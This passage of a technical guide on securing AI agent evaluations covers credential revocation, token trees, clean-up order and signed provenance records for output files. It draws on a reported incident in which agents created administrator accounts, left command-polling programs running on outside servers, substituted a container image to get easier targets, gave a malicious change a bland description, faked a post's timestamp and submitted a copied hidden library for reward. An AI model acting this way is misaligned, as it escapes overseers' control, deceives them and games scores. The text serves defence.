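The calculation covers one credential at a time. During a run, an agent may use its credential to create an account, add a key, schedule a job or obtain more tokens. These accounts, keys, jobs and tokens can keep working after the original credential expires. The leftover administrator accounts and signing key at OpenAI gave access this way.

According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent created an administrator account on the package repository at 16:48 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation's runs at 17:37 and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning. If the agent's run was among the first they stopped, the account outlasted it by about 7 hours, regardless of when the agent's own credentials expired.

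Programs an agent installs on machines the evaluator doesn't control can also keep running after the agent's run ends. On 11 July, an agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The program didn't depend on the agent's sandbox, so another agent could have continued to control it after the first agent's run ended.

Resetting an agent's container can also leave credentials in place. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, agents set up automatic monitoring that posted to their message board about waves of container resets. The board was on a separate service, so a reset could clear an agent's container without removing the board or any credentials on it.

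### Tracking access by parent run

To cancel everything a run created, the evaluator needs a record that links each item to the run. Vault keeps such a record for tokens. When the holder of a token uses it to create another, the new token becomes a child of the first, and revoking the parent also revokes its children and all their leases. HashiCorp's *Parent Child Token Hierarchy* gives an example in which a child token with more than 13 minutes left stopped working about four minutes later, when its parent's five-minute lifetime ended.

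HashiCorp's *Tokens* describes how a scheduler, the program that starts jobs, can revoke a job's token without keeping a copy of it. When the scheduler creates the token, it also receives an accessor, a reference that can look up, renew or revoke the token but doesn't reveal it. The scheduler stores the accessor with the job's number and uses it to revoke the token when the job finishes. A harness could do the same with run identities, so that someone who stole its records couldn't use the runs' tokens.

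Each run should have its own token tree. If every run's token were a child of one harness token, all the runs would lose access when that token expired. The harness can instead create an orphan token, which has no parent, for each run and make the run's other tokens its children. The run must not be able to create orphans, because revoking its main token wouldn't revoke them. In Vault, logging in through another authentication method produces an orphan, so the run shouldn't have a second way to log in.

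Vault's batch tokens could reduce the work for large evaluations because they need no storage. Nobody can revoke a batch token directly, but one with a parent stops working when its parent is revoked. Each run could have one ordinary token as the parent and use batch tokens for its requests.

Tokens from an exchange need a similar link. Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* describes an identity platform where revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it, but revoking a derived token leaves the original valid. The platform can do this because it issues all of the tokens. If a run exchanged its token with an issuer at another company, the evaluator would have to ask that company to revoke the new token.

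Neither kind of tree includes accounts that the agent creates inside another service. The simplest remedy is to not give the task permission to create accounts, keys or scheduled jobs. If a task needs this permission, the service should record the run identity with each new item so that the harness can find and delete it.

An agent that has forged an administrator token won't leave a reliable record of this kind, so the evaluator also needs an inventory of the accounts, keys and scheduled jobs that each service is supposed to have. Anything that isn't in the inventory needs an explanation. Comparing a service with its inventory will reveal an extra account, but may not show which run created it if many runs use the service at once.

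### OpenAI's planned shutdown tools

A suspicious run may be part of a larger problem. In its technical report, OpenAI says it is developing tools that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. In the running example, they could stop all software repairs, every run of one agent program, or only the runs of `repair-042`. They would look up which runs to stop in the private table that links run identities to tasks, models and agent programs.

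OpenAI's clean-up in July shows why finding every affected run is hard. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind most of the attack. It later found one more version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

To speed up decisions, OpenAI also plans for its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

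The planned tools halt workloads, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its description whether they also cancel credentials. They should do both, because a copied token can still work after the agent stops. The design by Artis can revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or a whole chain of delegated tokens. An evaluator could combine the two by sending every shutdown order to the harness and the token issuer at the same time.

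### Cleaning up without losing evidence

Deleting everything at once would end most of the run's access but could also destroy evidence of what the agent did. OpenAI handled this reasonably well on 5 July, when responders took the compromised repository offline but kept its storage. Later that month, before removing files from the outside storage account that agents had been using, the company saved copies. The Hugging Face credentials in these files helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

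For a run that may have misbehaved, the harness could clean up in this order:

1. It records the end of the run and stops passing on the agent's actions.
2. It tells the issuer to refuse new tokens and renewals for the run.
3. The issuer revokes the run's token and every token derived from it.
4. The harness cuts off the sandbox's network and freezes its programs.
5. It copies the sandbox's files and, if possible, its memory to storage that no run can read.
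6. It saves the details of any accounts, keys and scheduled jobs the run created in other services, then deletes them.
7. It destroys the sandbox and tests that the old access fails.

The issuer must stop renewing credentials before it revokes them. Otherwise, a program in the sandbox could obtain a new token just after the issuer cancelled the old one. Freezing the programs before shutting them down preserves their memory, which may contain commands or keys that they never saved to a file. A copy of that memory may also contain working credentials issued elsewhere, so its storage needs protection even after the issuer has revoked everything it can. If an account is still active and dangerous, responders should disable it immediately and save its details afterwards.

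For most runs, the harness can keep its usual logs and skip copying the sandbox. An evaluator who keeps a sandbox for debugging should still revoke the run's credentials.

Inspect calls a function to destroy the sandbox when each attempt ends, and another when the whole group of tasks finishes, in case something interrupted the first. An operator can also start a clean-up by hand. For sandboxes in the cloud service Modal, Meridian Labs' add-on attaches a label that identifies Inspect as their creator, and the bulk clean-up command terminates every sandbox with that label. The label doesn't identify the run, so an evaluator who wants to remove only one run's sandboxes should add the run's identity when creating them.

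#### Testing that old access fails

Revocation can fail unnoticed, so the harness should try the old credential before it closes its record of the run. For `repair-042-7c1e90ab`, the run's proxy could keep the last token for `output-store` and, after the expected delay, try to write a harmless test file to the location the token permits. The store should reject this request but should have accepted the same kind of request during the run, because a misspelled path could also cause a rejection.

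A test of revocation that checks only the error code could pass while the old token still works for other requests, because Vault returns 403 both for a revoked token and for a valid token that lacks a permission. Only the response to a revoked or otherwise invalid token includes the words "invalid token".

The harness should try the revoked token on every server set up to accept it, because one of them may have missed the revocation. It should also try to log in with any accounts and keys it deleted, and compare each service with its inventory again. If any of these checks finds remaining access, the harness should hold back new runs that could reach the service until somebody has removed that access.

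## Linking output files to the run that made them

Run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` leaves a patch called `fix.patch`, and so does every retry of the task. The grader has to give each score to the run that earned it. The file's name, the name of its folder, an author field and a signature line at the bottom can't settle the matter if the agent wrote them. Each is only a claim, which the agent may have got wrong or made up. An agent in any other run could type "produced by run repair-042-7c1e90ab" just as easily. (A signature line is ordinary text, unlike a digital signature.)

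### Names that agents gave themselves

The agents on OpenAI's message board chose their own names, which were confusing even when nobody meant to deceive. According to METR, the agent that started the main board in July named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, which involved a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task joined under a similar name, which it said it chose to distinguish itself from the first agent. METR gives this name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the second half.

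The investigators took "PHASEONE" for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. At first they also couldn't tell whether each name belonged to a single agent. After they received more transcripts, they concluded that it usually did, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

The agents made similar mistakes. On 13 July, one admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. A different agent worried about deliberate forgery because, on an unauthenticated board, "names can be posted by anyone".

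Some agents then created key pairs, posted the public keys beside their names, and signed their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and the board held 429 signed messages. A valid signature proved that a message came from whoever had posted the key, but not that the agent was entitled to the name, because nobody had checked the name when the key was posted. An issuer makes that check for a run identity. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

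Agents can also deliberately mislabel their work. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave a malicious code change a bland title and description, apparently to avoid notice. An evaluator who sorted output files by the agents' descriptions would have classified the change as routine diagnostics.

### Tracing 100 messages

To find out how much of the board's activity its transcripts covered, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding fragments of files. An AI agent then searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that produced each message. It found the responsible agent for 99 messages and the exact action for 93 of those.

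The gaps mostly had ordinary causes. Some transcripts ended before the message appeared. A program that an agent had left running posted one message hours after the agent's transcript ended. Two more came from an agent whose container had reset, which erased part of its record. The agent later saw these two messages on the board and didn't remember sending them, so asking it wouldn't have helped.

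METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%.

The result also depended on having the right transcripts, and METR had only about 285 on its second visit. An earlier sample contained 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, of which METR could trace three. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search.

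Working backwards like this takes a lot of effort. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long and had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. The whole investigation used about $400,000 of AI credits, although tracing messages was only one part of it.

Transcripts are imperfect evidence, since about 7% of those METR examined contained falsified tool records. METR says that agents' edits to log files inside their containers did not affect its transcripts, because a different mechanism recorded the transcripts. An evaluator can do the same for output files by keeping a record outside the sandbox of which run each file came from, made when the file arrives.

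### Recording the origin as the file arrives

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype in which the software that hosts the agent computes a digest of each output and signs a record of it. The agent has no signing key and can't fill in any of the signed fields.

In the running example, the storage service `output-store` is well placed to do this, because it receives the patch and learns the sender's identity from the run's certificate. The steps would be:

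1. Before the run starts, the harness derives the output location, `outputs/repair-042-7c1e90ab/fix.patch`, from the run identity.
2. The issuer grants the run a credential that can write to this location and nowhere else.
3. The agent saves its patch in the sandbox, and the run's proxy uploads it. The store authenticates the run and records its identity with the upload. It ignores any names inside the file.
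4. When the run ends, the harness tells the store to close the location. The store then refuses all further writes to it.
5. The store computes the digest of the bytes it holds and signs a provenance record.
6. The store adds the record to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
7. The harness gives the grader the run identity and the digest. The grader fetches the file, computes the digest again, and verifies the record before it scores anything.

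The store has to close the location to uploads before it computes the digest. Otherwise, a late upload could replace the file, and the record would describe a patch that no longer existed. For the same reason, the grader should score the copy whose digest it has just computed instead of downloading the file again.

The provenance record for the patch could look like this, with the digest shortened:

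```
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "outputs/repair-042-7c1e90ab/fix.patch",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9b2f61c0...e84a17d3" }
    }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "run": "spiffe://lab.example/run/repair-042-7c1e90ab",
    "recordedBy": "spiffe://lab.example/output-store",
    "sizeInBytes": 1184,
    "lastWrite": "2026-12-01T13:42:07Z",
    "locationClosed": "2026-12-01T13:42:09Z"
  }
}
```

The record doesn't include the model or the agent program, because the store can't observe them. The harness records both in its private table of run identities. If each system signs only what it has observed, an investigator who finds an error knows which system to examine.

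The harness can sign a second record containing the digest of the run's transcript. TRACE, a draft format for records of agent activity, includes the model's identity and a digest of the tool transcript, but according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), it doesn't link that activity to the resulting software change. An evaluator needs records of both the activity and the change, so that someone who questions a score can find the patch and the transcript from the same run.

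Creating and verifying these records adds very little delay. In Liu and Yu's test on Amazon's cloud, creating a record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 5.0. These figures exclude the time for encrypted connections and for a separate key management service. At the same rates, `output-store` could sign records for 30,000 patches in under two minutes, and the grader could verify them in about two and a half.

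The record is useful even when only one run is supposed to be able to write to the folder, because people make mistakes with permissions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users, advises against inferring a file's origin from access rules, because such rules are almost impossible to get right and keep right. One of its examples is an attack on the software company Codecov, in which the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the company's real one. A provenance record would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build.

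### What digests, attestations and logs prove

An attestation is a signed statement about something that has already happened. The provenance record becomes an attestation when the store signs it. The scheme also relies on digests and an append-only log, and each of the three mechanisms proves something different.

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The file's content matches the content somebody measured earlier | Who made the file, or when |
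| Signed attestation | The holder of the signing key made exactly this statement | That the statement is true or complete |
| Append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since the last independent check | That the entries were true when somebody added them |

#### Digests

The example uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. With 30,000 different files, the chance that any two share a digest by accident is about 30,000² / (2 × 2²⁵⁶), or 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹.

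A digest helps only if the agent can't replace it. If the sandbox held both the patch and its digest, the agent could change the patch and update the digest to match.

#### Attestations in in-toto and SLSA

in-toto is an open framework for attestations about the steps in producing software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, which can hold further claims about them. The record above follows this layout, apart from two fields that identify the format.

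Under the specification, software matches a file to a statement purely by digest, and the file's name is optional. A matching digest therefore doesn't confirm the run identity, which the grader has to compare separately.

The other rule is that when a statement lists digests from several functions, a match on any one of them is enough. With some older functions, such as MD5, an attacker can make two different files with the same digest. If a statement listed both an MD5 and a SHA-256 digest, and the grader accepted either, the statement would be only as reliable as MD5. The specification leaves the choice of functions to the people who produce and check the statements, so the grader should accept only strong ones.

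SLSA builds on in-toto with a standard record for software builds. The record has fields for the system that ran the build, the inputs, the start and finish times, and an identifier for that particular build. According to in-toto's software documentation, this identifier should be globally unique, so it is a natural place to store the run identity.

SLSA also distinguishes between provenance that merely exists, provenance that is authentic, and provenance that nobody can forge. A note in which the agent names its own run meets only the lowest standard. The store's signature makes the record authentic. To make it unforgeable, the evaluator must ensure that no run can access the signing key and no agent can influence the signed fields.

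Even then, as SLSA acknowledges, the verifier must trust the system that wrote the record. In the SolarWinds attack, one of SLSA's examples, the attacker took over the build system and inserted malicious code during each build. An agent that controlled `output-store` could similarly sign false records for any run, so the store needs as much protection as the issuer.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing agents, describes its current reports as unsigned files that anyone who handles them could edit. The protocol's developers plan to add digests and signed attestations.

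The checking software can fail too. Corgea's *sigstore-ruby verifier returns success for DSSE bundles with mismatched in-toto subject digest* describes a 2026 flaw in a program that verifies in-toto statements. One part of the program detected that a file didn't match its attestation, but another part ignored the result and reported success. An evaluator should therefore test the grader with an altered patch and confirm that the grader does not score the patch.

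#### Append-only logs

A log can link its entries by including the previous link's digest in each new one. If rᵢ is the record at position i and H is the digest function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing record 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every value after it. Someone with full control of the log could recompute all of these values, so the evaluator should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. Changing any record made before a copy will then produce a mismatch with that copy.

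METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered or deleted old messages on the message board, but it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster where the board ran. If OpenAI had kept a linked log and saved the log's latest value somewhere else on 13 July, METR could have tested whether anyone had changed the messages posted before then.

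An evaluator can also use a Merkle tree to show an outside auditor that one record is in the log without handing over the rest. Software combines the records' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. The proof for one record is the set of digests needed to recompute that final value. For 30,000 records, the proof needs at most 15 digests, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768. At 32 bytes per digest, that is 480 bytes.

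### Tags that move and digests that don't

Names cause the same problem for the software a run uses. A container starts from an image, a packaged set of files. People usually refer to an image by a tag, a readable name. Whoever controls the image repository can point the tag at a different image, so two runs that request `calendar-sandbox:stable` a day apart may start with different software. Requesting the image by its digest avoids this, because a digest always refers to the same content.

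On 9 July, agents at OpenAI tried to exploit names in this way. Each agent had to attack a target in a separate container. Agents used a flaw in Artifactory, the package repository, to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. If OpenAI's systems had then started or restarted a target by that name, they could have run the agents' image. An agent could then have completed its task against a target it controlled from the start.

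OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in Artifactory's cache succeeded, but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. METR also saw agents build easier versions of many targets, but never saw them get one used.

As METR understands it, two of the agents agreed to keep checking that their substitute, a modified image, was still in the cache and that its digest hadn't changed.

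A harness can detect a substituted image, whatever its name, by requesting every image by digest and checking that the digest of what it receives matches. The computer that starts the container should compute that digest itself, because a compromised cache could send the wrong image with a false report of its digest. The expected digest has to come from somewhere the agents can't write to, such as the task's definition.

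With fixed digests, the evaluator has to test each repaired image and enter its new digest by hand. This is partly an advantage in an evaluation, because no image can change unnoticed halfway through a comparison between models.

If the agents' substitution had worked, a provenance record for the output would have been entirely correct, but the score would still have been worthless. The harness should therefore record the digests of a run's inputs as well as its outputs. The inputs to `repair-042` are the sandbox image, the repository at version `4f2a91c` and the approved packages. SLSA's format already has a field for inputs and their digests.

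### Testing the link on difficult files

#### Identical files from two runs

Suppose the fault in `calendar-lib` is a single wrong character, and runs `repair-042-7c1e90ab` and `repair-042-e85d2f16` both correct it. Their patches are identical and have the same digest, so under in-toto's matching rule, either run's record matches either file. The grader must therefore look up each patch by both run identity and digest. The store may keep one copy of identical content to save space, but it needs a separate record for each run.

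#### A copied answer

If two runs produce identical patches, the digests match whether the second run copied the first or wrote the same patch independently. Coincidence is the more likely explanation when the patch corrects one character, but it is hardly credible when the patches are 300 lines long and share the same variable names and comments. In that case, the evaluator can check the store's log to see whether the second run read the first run's file. If the second run's credential worked as intended, the run couldn't have read that file, and the evaluator has to look for another way it could have obtained the patch.

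#### A late upload

An agent might leave a program running that tries to upload an improved patch two minutes after the run ends. The run's tokens last five minutes, so the program may still have a valid one. The store rejects the upload anyway because the location is closed, and it logs the attempt.

The harness needs a rule, set in advance, for uploads that are unfinished when the run ends. Without one, an agent could lose its result because of a slow network. The harness could wait a few seconds for any upload that began before the agent submitted its work, then close the upload location and discard whatever is incomplete.

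All the times in the record should come from the store's clock. The computer that writes a file sets the file's modification time, and an agent with enough control over that computer can change it. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent gained administrator rights in its environment and changed the time.

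#### A link to somewhere else

A symbolic link is a file that contains only the location of another file. Programs that open the link usually get the other file's content. If an agent leaves a link in place of `fix.patch`, a collection program with wider access could follow it and copy a file that the agent had no permission to read, which would make the collection program a confused deputy. The store would then correctly record that the content arrived from this run, even though the agent had never seen it.

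The run's proxy should accept only ordinary files and refuse links. It should also have no access that the run lacks, in case the check fails. When a task asks for a whole folder, the same rules apply to every item in it. The digest covers the bytes the store received, so editing a file elsewhere later cannot change the submission.

#### A file passed between runs

On OpenAI's board, PHASEONE10841 gave its findings to the newer run, PHASEONE[big], in an encoded file because PHASEONE[big] had far more of its budget left. If PHASEONE[big] had based its submission on that file, a provenance record would have correctly identified PHASEONE[big] as the sender but would not have included PHASEONE10841's work. The record shows which run delivered a file, which may not be the run that wrote it.

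Linking files to runs matters because METR identified at least 5,855 files on the board. If the first run also saves a file to the store, the evaluator may notice two records with the same digest, but changing a single space in the second copy produces a new digest. Records of what each run read are more useful, provided the runs exchanged the file through a service that keeps them.

Some evaluations pass files between runs on purpose, for example when one agent writes a patch and another reviews it. The harness should then list the patch's digest and the first run's identity among the inputs to the second run.

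If the two agents belong to different organisations, both organisations should sign the link between their records. Liu and Yu compared three ways to record such a handover. In two of them, only the receiving organisation signed, so an attacker who stole its key could attach new work to any earlier record as if the other organisation had delegated it. The third required both signatures and rejected the false link.

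### A true record of a copied answer

This scheme would not have flagged the agent that, in an OpenAI training run, submitted an exact copy of the hidden software library it was supposed to recreate. The agent's own run delivered the file, so the store would have signed an accurate record, and the grader would have rewarded the copy, just as it did.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating provenance as proof that work meets its requirements. SLSA likewise doesn't cover code quality. According to *AI Identity* (2026), provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does.

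The evaluator could easily have exposed this copy by comparing digests of the submitted files with digests of the files in the hidden library, because exact copies have matching digests. The program making the comparison needs only the digest of the reference solution, not the solution itself. *The Evaluation Context Protocol* describes a similar plan to store expected answers in a form that software can check but the agent's developers can't read.

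A match should prompt a review instead of an automatic zero, since two honest programmers can write the same one-line fix. An agent can also avoid a match by renaming a variable after copying, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out copying. The agent shouldn't see the digest, because if the answer is short, such as a four-digit code, a program can find it by computing the digest of every possibility until one matches.

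Repeating the work won't settle the question either. Programmers can check some software builds by rebuilding from the same source and comparing digests, but *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that this fails when a model can produce different outputs from the same input.

The paper tests a stronger link, in which a security chip signs a statement covering both the computer's state and the output's digest. The check rejected a substituted output and an old statement presented as new. The experiment used an artificial record instead of a real agent's work, so it mainly shows that the mechanism works. A copied library would also pass this check if the agent submitted it from the approved computer.

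To judge whether the work was honest, the evaluator has to examine what the agent did before it submitted the file. OpenAI says most of the cheating it found involved answers from public websites or version history. For a suspicious patch to `calendar-lib`, a reviewer would check whether the run requested anything later than version `4f2a91c`, and whether the transcript shows the agent finding the fault before it wrote the fix. The run identity in the provenance record also appears in the logs of the repository server and `pkg-mirror`, so the reviewer can go straight from the patch to the run's requests without searching a thousand transcripts, as METR had to.
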